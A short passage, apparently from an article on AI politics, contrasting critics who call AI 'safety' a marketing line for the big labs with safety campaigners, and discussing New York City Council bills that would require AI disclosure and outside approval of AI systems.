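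Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* argues that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's political allies use "safety" mostly as marketing, and that organizers would be more strategic to campaign against concentrated wealth and power than to debate superintelligence. Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir distrusts traditional safety groups because he thinks they are too willing to let AI proceed. Transformer quotes him accusing them of "coziness around AI development".

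These critics could still support many of the same laws as the safety campaigners. The bills before the New York City Council would make companies disclose information about their AI tools and require outside approval of AI systems in the city. The socialists' guide called these bills weak, which was an argument for stronger ones. Outside approval could protect a tenant from a faulty face recognition system even if the council had proposed it out of fear of human extinction. It would do little about a dangerous model in a California laboratory, because a city council has no authority there.
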